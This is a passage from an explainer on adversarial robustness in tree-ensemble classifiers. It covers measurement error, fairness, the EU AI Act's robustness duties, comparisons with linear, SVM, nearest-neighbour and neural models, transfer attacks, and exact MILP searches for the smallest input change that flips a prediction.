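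There is only weak evidence that making a classifier more robust improves it in other ways, as it should if fragility is a symptom of poor learning. The boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues trained on altered digits made about one fewer mistake on the test set than the original boosted trees, but their trees were also deeper, and they became easier to fool under three of the four distance measures. In neural network research, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the inventors of the small-change test for images meant it as a toy problem and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. The best solutions instead optimised the test score directly, and they didn't seem to help against other kinds of change. A better score after robust training is therefore not good evidence that a defect has gone, even though a poor score may well reveal one.

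### Measurement errors

Inputs can be slightly wrong even when there is no attacker. Sensors are imprecise, people misremember dates and clerks round figures. If the classifier would have given a different answer for the correct values, the outcome depended on the error.

ε-robustness gives an exact guarantee against measurement error. If no recorded value is off by more than ε, the true input lies within ε of the recorded one in L∞, so a classifier that is ε-robust at the recorded input gives both the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the measurement error too. We can also use the margins of error to choose ε. If a temperature reading can be off by 0.1 degrees and a weight by half a kilogram, we can divide each feature by its own margin of error and test with ε = 1.

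In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a worrying example in a boosted-tree model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant. One of its features is the average number of concave points in the outlines of the cells, and a higher number usually means cancer is more likely. But with the other features fixed at certain values, a tiny increase in this number made the predicted likelihood drop sharply and then jump back up. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. A small measurement error in that range could change the prediction, although a patient with that exact combination of values may never exist.

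That last point is a general objection to worst-case tests when there is no attacker, because measurement errors aren't aimed at a model's weak spots. Suppose tree A changes its answer if one feature rises by more than 0.01, and tree B changes its answer only if ten features all rise by more than 0.01 at once. Both trees have an $r^*$ of 0.01 in L∞. But if each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, tree A's answer changes 46% of the time and tree B's about 0.04% of the time. Someone who knows the error distribution well would do better to simulate errors and count the changed answers than to compare the two values of $r^*$.

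However, we often don't know what the errors will be like. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or appearance of the images. Suppose new instruments have no random error but read 0.05 too high on all ten of tree B's features. The tree's answer now changes every time, which the earlier simulation did not reveal. A worst-case test would have revealed it, because it covers every error within ε, no matter how often each occurs or whether the errors are related. This is the strongest argument for a worst-case test when there is no attacker. The drawback is that we may reject a model because of combinations of errors that never occur.

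The guarantee also covers only changes up to size ε, and a change in the source of the data can easily be larger. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes little difference to a person, but for most photographs it is a large change by all the usual distance measures. For such cases, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of harmless changes, using some in training and testing the model on the others. This gives no guarantee, but it checks how well the model handles kinds of harmless change that were not used in training.

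### People who are nearly alike

Two applicants with almost the same record would have good reason to complain if a university admitted only one of them. Researchers call the underlying principle individual fairness: similar people should get similar treatment. Chandra and colleagues note its close connection with Lipschitz continuity, a standard way to limit how fast a score can change. If $f(x)$ is now the score rather than the final answer, there must be a number $L$ such that

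$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y .$$

This requirement applies to the whole model, including how it treats pairs of people who don't appear in any test set. The distance also has to reflect the similarities that matter for the decision, and choosing those similarities is as much a moral question as a technical one.

A tree's score can't satisfy the condition for any $L$ unless it is the same everywhere, because the score jumps at a threshold and two inputs on either side can be as close together as we like. Logistic regression is smoother and gives nearly identical applicants nearly identical scores, but the university still has to admit or reject each one, and that decision jumps at the cut-off.

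A classifier is sometimes right to give different answers for nearly identical inputs. Chandra and colleagues point out that if a university admits only students above a certain grade, some students with almost identical grades will get different decisions. A tree that has learned the cut-off exactly isn't robust for these students, and making it robust for them would mean misclassifying some.

Chandra and colleagues propose looking for a narrower fault, which they call a glitch: the model's answer changes and then changes back as a single feature increases slightly. For example, a model might reject a student with a grade of 8.6, admit an otherwise identical student with 8.65 and reject another with 8.7. An ordinary cut-off is not a glitch, and no cut-off can explain these decisions, which would be hard to justify to the student with 8.7. A glitch is only a reason to look more closely, because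 some real relationships go up and down, and Chandra and colleagues found one glitch that matched the training data.

For this purpose, $r^*$ may be more useful for describing a single decision than for grading the model. A small $r^*$ means that a slightly different record would have changed the applicant's result. The university could have a person review that application, whether or not the nearby boundary is a mistake.

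### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness only in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or decide on university admissions. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against adversarial examples, which the law describes as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. This description doesn't require the change to be small, so heavily altered inputs count as well.

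Nolte and colleagues explain that the law splits what computer scientists call robustness into "robustness", which covers unintended errors, and "cybersecurity", which covers deliberate attacks. The measurement argument therefore falls under "robustness". The wording is slightly stricter for unintended errors, perhaps because a provider has more control over them than over attackers. The duties also apply to the whole system rather than the model alone, so back-up plans, for example, can contribute to its robustness.

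Article 15 doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum score, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues read "appropriate" as depending on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the law allows some risk to remain. The article doesn't mention any particular type of model. Nolte and colleagues count rules that a program infers from data as an AI model, but not rules that experts write by hand. On that reading, the law covers a decision tree trained on past loans if a bank uses it to assess creditworthiness, but a flow chart written by the bank's staff wouldn't count as an AI model.

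*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. For uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

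International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems in general, treats robustness as part of reliability. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, has a narrower scope. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that includes evasion and isn't limited to neural networks. None of these documents sets a numerical level of robustness that every classifier must reach, so developers have to choose and justify their own distance and budget.

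## How do tree models compare with other classifiers?

When Kantchelian and colleagues computed $r^*$ for seven models on the same handwritten digits, the two tree ensembles were among the most accurate and the easiest to fool. The main reason seems to be where ordinary training puts a tree's decision boundary. We start the comparison with linear classifiers because the exact formula for their $r^*$ shows what makes them robust.

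### Linear classifiers and support vector machines

Suppose a linear classifier has weights 3 and 4 and a threshold term of −5, and the input is (1, 1). The score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so an attacker has to lower it by 2 to reach the boundary. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The most that a change of size 1 can move it is called the dual norm of $w$:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta .$$

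A change twice as large can move the score twice as far, so the attacker reaches the boundary at

$$r^* = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_*} .$$

Each distance measure gives a different dual norm:

| Distance | Best use of the budget | Dual norm | $r^*$ | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Change only the feature with the largest weight | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| L2 | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.76, 0.68) |
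| L∞ | Change both features by the full amount | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (0.714, 0.714) |

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) note in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that only the simplest models have a formula like this.

Doubling the weights and the threshold term doubles both the score and the dual norm, so $r^*$ stays the same. A large score is therefore a sign of robustness only if the weights are small. SVM training adds a loss for each training example whose score is less than 1 on the correct side, so an example with no loss has an $r^*$ of at least $1/\|w\|_*$. It also penalises large weights, which is known as regularisation and is usually done to keep the model simple.

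Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that the penalty also has an exact meaning in terms of robustness. Write $y_i$ for the class of training example $x_i$, coded as +1 or −1, and suppose an attacker can move the training examples by a total of $c$. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for any $w$ and $b$

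$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_i \max\bigl[1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\bigr] \;=\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\bigl[1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b),\, 0\bigr] .$$

The left side is the worst loss the attacker can cause, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. At least one example must be on the wrong side of the boundary, and its loss rises steadily as the attacker pushes it further, so using the whole budget on it adds $c\,\|w\|_*$. Spreading the budget over several examples can't add more, because moving an example raises its loss by at most the distance moved times $\|w\|_*$. The two sides are therefore equal, and training with the penalty is the same as training against this attacker.

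In an SVM, penalising the length of the weight vector protects against L2 changes to the input, and penalising the sum of the absolute weights protects against L∞ changes.

However, the attacker in the theorem is much weaker than the one in the definition of adversarial accuracy, because all the training examples share a single budget. With 10,000 examples and $c = 10$, an even split would allow each to move by only 0.001. Xu and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to let every example move by the full amount at once, and cite evidence that ordinary regularisation often works better when the changes are noise. But a spammer can disguise every message, and disguising one doesn't limit how much the next can change. Regularisation therefore helps against deliberate attacks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness at a chosen ε for each input.

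Kernel SVMs have a similar guarantee, but it applies to changes in a different space, where the kernel's similarity score becomes an ordinary dot product. For the RBF kernel, the equality may fail, since a linear boundary in that space can always separate the training examples. The right side is then only an upper bound on the worst loss. Still, a small change to the input can produce only a small change in that space. If the kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2)$, a change of L2 size $t$ moves the input there by

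$$\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\gamma t^2}} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.04$, the value Kantchelian and colleagues used, an input change of size 1 moves the point by 0.28 in the RBF kernel's feature space. The score can therefore change by at most 0.28 times the length of the weight vector in that space. This limit can still be large if the weights are large, but it rules out the sudden jumps that occur in trees.

### Nearest neighbours

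Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that a nearest-neighbour classifier's $r^*$ at an input shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, if $k$, the number of neighbours that vote, stays fixed and both classes occur around that input. The proof assumes that the inputs are spread continuously, with no gaps or clumps at single points, and that the share of each class varies smoothly near the input.

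Suppose a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier uses $k = 5$, and 90% of the examples around an input are legitimate and 10% are malicious. A typical group of five neighbours has about a 0.9% chance of a malicious majority. But as we collect more data, even a tiny region around the input comes to contain thousands of separate groups of five. Some will have a malicious majority by chance, and the attacker only has to find one.

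In an example where no classifier could be right more than 90% of the time, a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed $k$ becomes fragile to small perturbations as the training data grows, but even with a single neighbour it is right 82% of the time. The fragility comes from inputs whose class is uncertain. Wang and colleagues show that a fixed $k$ can be robust where every input in the surrounding region belongs to the same class.

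They also prove that the fragility disappears if $k$ grows fast enough, roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of training examples. With that many votes, chance majorities become very unlikely everywhere at once. The classifier then becomes as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the true probabilities and always chooses the likelier class. If the Bayes optimal classifier changes its answer near an input, so will the nearest-neighbour classifier.

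Wang and colleagues consider this $k$ too large to use. One of their experiments had 2,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Without the theorem's constant factor, the expression gives about 3,450 neighbours for that experiment, more than the whole training set. With two features instead of 784, it gives about 174. They don't know whether $k$ needs to be this large, or what happens for values in between.

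One practical way to make a nearest-neighbour classifier more robust is to remove some of the training examples, then give each input the label of its single nearest remaining neighbour. The algorithm keeps an example if a clear majority of its neighbours share its label and the same is true of every example nearby. It then removes as few of the other examples as it can, so that no two examples with different labels remain close together. On an artificial dataset with two features, and on measurements of abalone shells, this classifier withstood attacks of every size tested better than an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. On handwritten 1s and 7s, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. These tests used attacks rather than proofs, so the true adversarial accuracies could be lower than those measured.

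### Why ordinary trees are brittle

In a linear classifier, the inputs with the largest scores are the furthest from the boundary. A tree's score doesn't measure distance, because every input that reaches a leaf gets the same score, whether it is far from the nearest threshold or almost touching it. The jumps in score at the thresholds would matter little if the thresholds were far from ordinary inputs, but ordinary training chooses a threshold by which examples fall on each side, without considering how close they are to it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten points and two features. A split on one feature classifies eight points correctly, but all ten are so close to the threshold that an attacker can push any of them across it, which reduces the accuracy to zero in the worst case. A split on the other feature classifies seven correctly no matter what the attacker does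 within the same budget. Ordinary training chooses the first split because it is more accurate when there is no attack.

Andriushchenko and Hein examined boosted trees trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are completely black or white, with values of 0 or 1. The ordinary trees put many of their thresholds very close to those values, so a slight change in brightness could move a pixel across a threshold. A model trained to be robust had nearly all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

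A threshold near 0 can still help to separate two classes if a pixel is always black in one and sometimes faintly grey in the other. The training algorithm does not account for how easily an attacker can add a little grey.

The resulting fragility varies greatly between tasks. Andriushchenko and Hein calculated the exact adversarial accuracy of ordinary boosted trees with up to four levels of tests, and of boosted stumps, which are trees with a single test:

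| Task | ε in L∞ | Standard accuracy, trees | Adversarial accuracy, trees | Adversarial accuracy, stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Cod-rna | 0.025 | 96.6% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.3 | 99.9% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
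| Traffic signs: 100 km/h and roadworks | 8/255 | 99.1% | 94.0% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs: 30 and 70 km/h | 8/255 | 85.8% | 68.6% | 46.3% |

The budgets differ, so we can't use the table to rank the tasks. But the roadworks result shows that an ordinary tree ensemble can keep most of its accuracy under a worst-case change.

Deeper trees are often easier to fool, at least in random forests. Gerlach and colleagues searched for perturbation budgets at tree depths from 3 to 9. Deeper forests had smaller budgets on three datasets, but the small ionosphere dataset showed no clear pattern. They suggest that shallow trees already capture what can be learned from a small dataset, so further splits add little.

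One possible explanation is that a deep tree resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier with a small $k$. Each split divides the space more finely, until a few unusual training examples can determine the prediction for a small region that may lie close to ordinary inputs. The boosted models don't follow this pattern, since the trees in the table were deeper than the stumps but had higher adversarial accuracy on six of the eight tasks. This doesn't contradict the result for forests, because boosting combines its trees differently, but it means that depth alone is a poor guide to robustness.

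Gerlach and colleagues saw little sign that adding trees makes a forest more robust once it has enough of them, although one might expect a larger vote to average out the weaknesses of individual trees. They leave the reason open. Perhaps many trees rely on the same features and have thresholds close to the same ordinary inputs, so that one small change can flip many votes at once.

### Seven models on the same digits

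Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models on 11,876 images of handwritten 2s and 6s and measured their error on 1,990 others. They then chose 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it, measuring size by the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

| Model | Main settings | Test error | Search for $r^*$ |
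|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, penalty on absolute weights | – | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, penalty on squared weights | – | 1.5% | Exact |
| Combined linear classifiers | 30 for each class | 0.20% | Exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | Exact |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact |
| Neural network | Three hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | Heuristic |
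| SVM with RBF kernel | γ = 0.04 | 0.25% | Heuristic |

The combined model calculates 30 linear scores for each class and compares the highest ones. Its boundary consists of many flat pieces, so it can separate classes that a single linear classifier can't.

The random forest and the boosted trees were the least robust models under all four distance measures, and changes that were tiny in L1 or L2 distance were enough to make them misclassify. The SVM appeared to be the most robust, consistent with an earlier result from Goodfellow and colleagues. The neural network and the combined linear classifiers were about equally robust, although they work quite differently.

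Among the linear models, the one with a penalty on absolute weights was much easier to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues say this is because the penalty tends to leave large weights on a few pixels. Their explanation fits best when perturbations are measured by L1 distance, where only the largest weight matters. It is less convincing for L∞ distance, where the sum of the absolute weights matters, because the penalty keeps that sum down.

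Chen and colleagues later trained boosted trees with the same number of trees, depth and learning rate. They computed the exact $r^*$, the smallest L∞ perturbation that changes the model's prediction, for 100 digits. The average was 0.064, so changing each pixel by about a sixteenth of the range from black to white was typically enough.

Accuracy gave almost no indication of these differences. The five most accurate models differed by about one mistake on the whole test set. The linear models made about 30 mistakes each but were harder to fool than the trees on the 100 chosen images. That comparison somewhat favours the linear models because it leaves out the digits they got wrong, which an attacker wouldn't need to change.

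The search was exact for the trees, the logistic regressions and the combined linear classifiers, so the trees were the most fragile of these on the 100 images. For the SVM and the neural network, the researchers used gradient descent for three of the distances and a step-by-step search for L0. The SVM's first place in the ranking, and the lead of both models over the trees, could partly reflect a weak search.

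The benchmark also covers only one easy two-class task. The researchers tuned the seven models for accuracy on the test set, not robustness, so other settings with the same accuracy might have produced a different ranking.

Later work suggests that the trees came last partly because of how they were trained. Andriushchenko and Hein compared boosted trees trained to be robust with image networks designed to be provably robust. On images of ten kinds of clothing, with ε = 0.1 in L∞, the trees had a verified accuracy of 76.8%. The better of two networks had an accuracy of only 73.4% under attack, so the trees were certainly more robust at that ε. On all ten handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, the best network had a verified accuracy of 92.0%, while the trees had an adversarial accuracy of 87.5%. The best network was also ahead on small colour photographs, with 32.0% against 25.3%. Neural networks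 are commonly used for images, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein say their trees are meant mainly for tabular data.

Comparisons between random forests and boosted trees also depend on the measure. In experiments by Gerlach and colleagues, forests had higher adversarial accuracy on five of six datasets, but they also had higher standard accuracy on all six. Under attack, boosted trees lost a smaller share of their correct answers than forests did on the malware data (20% versus 29%) and the ionosphere data (6% versus 10%), but a larger share on the fraud data (96% versus 87%). The shares differed little on the other three datasets.

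Tests by Scionis and colleagues show that neural networks were still vulnerable in 2026, including many trained to resist attacks. Comparing them fairly with trees remains hard. According to Gerlach and colleagues, exact verification is generally possible for tree ensembles but not for state-of-the-art networks, so a network's measured robustness is more likely than a tree ensemble's to be an overestimate.

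### Adversarial examples that fool several models

Trees have no useful gradient, but this only stops attacks that need the tree's own gradient. An attacker who has the model can read its thresholds and work out which ones to cross. An attacker who can only submit inputs can pick a direction, find how far the input must move before the answer changes, and then adjust the direction to shorten that distance. Chen and colleagues used an attack of this kind and note that the distance to the boundary usually varies smoothly, even though the tree's score does not. An attacker can also attack a different model and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the tree.

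*Transferability in Machine Learning* tested how well adversarial examples transfer between a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, all trained to recognise handwritten digits. The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were made for. The neural network was the least vulnerable, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression.

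These percentages aren't a fair measure of how well each model works as a source of attacks. The researchers gave most of the changes a similar total size but couldn't adjust the decision tree attack in the same way. Its changes were on average less than a tenth as large in L1 norm, so they were less likely to fool another model.

The perturbations computed from the gradients of the neural network and logistic regression changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, several times the average $r^*$ of the boosted trees on 2s and 6s. If a single tree also has many thresholds just above 0, brightening black pixels by that much will cross many of them, even if the attacker chose the changes for another model. This may explain much of the tree's vulnerability, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

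To test transfer between models of the same type, the researchers trained five versions of each model on separate sets of 10,000 images. Adversarial examples made for one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and the rate for neural networks was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker between two SVMs, two decision trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers. Trees grown on different images may choose different pixels and thresholds, so a small change designed for one tree can easily fail to cross another's thresholds. An attacker targeting a tree might therefore do better by making the examples on a smooth model than on a second tree.

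The same researchers attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They sent 800 queries to each service, trained a logistic regression to imitate its answers, and made adversarial examples against that regression. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers seem harder to attack through a substitute model. Wang and colleagues found that these attacks were less effective than attacks made with full knowledge of the classifier. Kernel-based substitutes, which also compare an input with stored examples, worked better than neural networks. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), changes of up to 0.5 reduced a robustly trained model's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still had 78% accuracy.

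The 78% measures how poorly those particular changes worked against nearest neighbours. It can't be the classifier's adversarial accuracy if the limit of 0.5 is in L∞, as is usual for these digits, because an attacker could then make all the images identical by turning every pixel mid-grey, and any classifier would be right on only about one in ten. When the researchers designed changes specifically for the nearest-neighbour classifier, the altered images began to look like digits of another class.

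It isn't clear why adversarial examples transfer between models. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, notes that they don't always transfer, even when both models are vulnerable. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes one explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Training data can contain patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Different kinds of model may learn the same patterns from the same data, so a change that reverses them would fool all of those models. Chen and colleagues see the same thing in their ten-point example, where one feature gives 80% accuracy on unaltered data but an attacker can easily reverse what it indicates.

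## How is the smallest change that fools a tree model found?

Checking every leaf of a single decision tree finds the smallest change, $r^*$, almost instantly. For an ensemble of hundreds of trees, finding it exactly can take an hour per input, so researchers often use faster searches that may miss it.

### One tree

Suppose a tree has two features. It first tests whether $x_1 \le 0.5$. If so, it labels the input A when $x_2 \le 0.7$ and B otherwise. If not, it labels the input A when $x_2 \le 0.3$ and B otherwise. The tests on the way to a leaf mark out a box, and every point in the box gets that leaf's label. The tree labels the input (0.45, 0.5) as A, and we want the nearest point that it labels B.

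| Leaf box | Answer | Change in $x_1$ | Change in $x_2$ | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.7$ | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.7$ | B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $x_1 > 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.3$ | A | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $x_1 > 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.3$ | B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The nearer of the two B boxes is 0.05 away, so $r^*$ is 0.05, although $x_1$ has to go slightly past 0.5.

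Chen and colleagues use the same method for a tree of any size. Their algorithm starts at the root with a box that covers the whole input space, and each test cuts the box along one feature. If a leaf box runs from $l_t$ to $r_t$ in feature $t$, an input has to move in that feature by

$$\max(l_t - x_t,\; 0,\; x_t - r_t) .$$

The largest of these movements is the L∞ distance to the box, and $r^*$ is the smallest such distance among boxes with a different answer. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features. A version that updates the distance while descending the tree takes time proportional to the number of nodes alone.

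The smallest change can involve several features at once, so checking only the nearest threshold isn't enough. Suppose we change the 0.3 in the example to 0.6. Moving $x_1$ past 0.5 now leaves the answer at A, and raising $x_2$ alone changes it only after an increase of 0.2. But raising $x_1$ by a little over 0.05 and $x_2$ by a little over 0.1 puts the input in a B box, so $r^*$ is 0.1. A search that changed one feature at a time would have found 0.2.

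### Why ensembles are harder

In an ensemble, every tree receives the same changed input, and a change that fools one tree may make it impossible to fool another. Suppose three trees vote on the input (0.45, 0.5), and all three are right. The first would be wrong if $x_1$ were above 0.5, the second if $x_1$ were below 0.4, and the third if $x_2$ were above 0.8. The first two trees each have an $r^*$ of only 0.05, but no value of $x_1$ fools them both. The attacker needs two wrong votes, so he has to fool the third tree, which makes the ensemble's $r^*$ 0.3.

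We could try every combination of leaves, one from each tree, and keep those whose boxes overlap. With 1,000 trees of 16 leaves, there are about $10^{1204}$ combinations. Most are impossible, but no known algorithm can always avoid a very long search. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that an algorithm that could would also solve 3-SAT, a famously hard logic problem, without such a search.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and the question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. To turn a list of $m$ conditions into an ensemble:

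1. Make each variable a feature, and let a value above 0.5 mean "true".
2. Make each condition a tree that tests its three variables in turn. Exactly one path breaks the condition. In the example, it is the path where $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false.
3. Give the leaf at the end of that path the value $-m$, and give all the tree's other leaves the value 1.

If an input meets every condition, each tree adds 1 and the total is $m$. If it breaks any condition, the total is at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$. The ensemble therefore has a positive score somewhere exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Because a proposed input can also be checked quickly, the problem is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every ensemble would give a fast method for a huge family of problems, for which no one has found one in decades. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

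The proof shows that some ensembles are hard to attack, but those ensembles are artificial. Kantchelian and colleagues noted that ensembles from ordinary training might still be easy to attack in practice. In a trained model, it is easy to find some input with the other answer, because any correctly classified example of the other class will do, but it takes time to find the closest one and show that nothing is closer.

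The number of features also affects how hard the search is. If 1,000 trees with 15 tests each use only two features, their thresholds cut the plane into at most about 56 million rectangles, and a computer can check them all. With 784 features, the same number of tests can produce more than $10^{1000}$ cells. Chen and colleagues prove that the exact smallest change can be found in polynomial time if either the number of features or the number of trees is fixed.

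### An exact search

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) asks for the smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to linear constraints, when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues worked out how to write the search for $r^*$ in this form, so that general-purpose software can solve it. They explain the method with a tree that has three tests, four leaves and two features, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The distances in their example fit these tests:

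- The root tests whether $x_0 < 2$.
- If so, the next test is $x_0 < 1$. It leads to leaf 1 (value −2) if true and leaf 2 (value 1) if false.
- If not, the next test is $x_1 < 1$. It leads to leaf 3 (value −1) if true and leaf 4 (value 2) if false.

(In the paper, the figure caption gives leaf 3 the value 1, but the program uses −1.) The input is (0, 3), which reaches leaf 1 and scores −2. The attacker wants a score of at least 0.

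Each test gets a **predicate variable** that is 1 if the changed input passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. The variables are $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, in the order above. For the original input, their values are 1, 1 and 0. Trees that contain the same test share one variable for it.

**Leaf variables.** Each leaf gets a variable, $l_1$ to $l_4$, which is 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

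**Consistency constraints.** A number below 1 is also below 2, so $p_1$ can't be 1 when $p_0$ is 0. The program writes this as $p_1 \le p_0$. In an ensemble, the thresholds for one feature from all the trees form a single chain of such inequalities, which rules out contradictory demands like the ones on $x_1$ in the three-tree vote. More constraints tie the leaves to the tests:

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1$$

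$$l_1 + l_2 = p_0 = 1 - (l_3 + l_4)$$

$$l_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - l_2, \qquad l_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_4 .$$

The top line allows only one leaf per tree. The middle line puts that leaf on the side of the tree that the root test selects, and the bottom line does the same for the two lower tests.

**The misclassification constraint.** The values of the chosen leaves must add up to a score on the other side of zero:

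$$-2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0 .$$

If the model has more than one tree, the sum includes the leaves of all of them. The constraint on this sum is the only one that links trees with no features in common.

**The objective.** The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and every value in an interval produces the same test results. The cheapest way into an interval is therefore to stop at its nearest edge. Moving $x_0$ from 0 into the interval from 1 to 2 takes a change of 1, and moving it to 2 or beyond takes a change of 2. Bringing $x_1$ from 3 to below 1 also takes a change of 2. The squared L2 distance is then

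$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2 ,$$

and the L0 distance is $1 - p_1 + p_2$. For L∞, the program adds one more variable, requires every feature's change to be no larger than that variable, and makes it as small as possible.

The cheapest way to reach each leaf is as follows:

| Leaf | $p_0, p_1, p_2$ | Squared L2 distance | Score | Fools the tree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −2 | No |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
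| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 8 | −1 | No |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

The attacker should raise $x_0$ from 0 to 1. For a single tree, checking the leaf boxes gives this answer with less computation, but the program works for any number of trees.

The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower limit on the distance. It then picks a variable and creates two branches, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. It drops any branch whose lower limit is larger than the smallest distance found so far, and continues until no branches remain.

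The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the solving time is hard to predict. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) timed the exact search in L∞ on boosted trees. It took 0.013 seconds per input for a breast cancer model with four trees, and 52 minutes for a model with 300 deeper trees trained on data from simulated particle collisions. For a model trained on forest cover data, it took about 10 minutes per input. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) needed less than 8 minutes for 10,000 inputs from a two-class version of the forest cover data, or about 0.05 seconds each. The two papers used different models and computers, so it is hard to judge from the dataset alone how difficult an ensemble will be to attack.

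It isn't clear whether random forests or boosted trees are harder to search. Zhang and colleagues found that the exact search was usually much faster on forests. On the collision data, it took 21 seconds for forests and 52 minutes for boosted trees. Cascioli and colleagues found the opposite, and on six of their ten datasets the exact search on forests reached a six-hour limit before trying all 10,000 inputs. Tree depth may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues limited their forests to at most eight levels of tests, while Cascioli and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset, which could have produced deeper trees.

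Robust training can make the exact search much slower. When Kantchelian and colleagues tried it on the boosted trees they had trained on altered digits, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine. They instead started the solver from a good solution found by a faster search, let it run for an hour and reported the smallest change it had found. Their figures for this model are therefore upper bounds on $r^*$. The model's first place in L0 may be partly due to the unfinished search, but its weakness in L1, L2 and L∞ is certain, because a longer search could only have found smaller changes.

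### Faster searches

#### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote a greedy search for L0. At each step, it makes the single-feature change that moves the model's score furthest in the attacker's favour, and it repeats this until the prediction flips.

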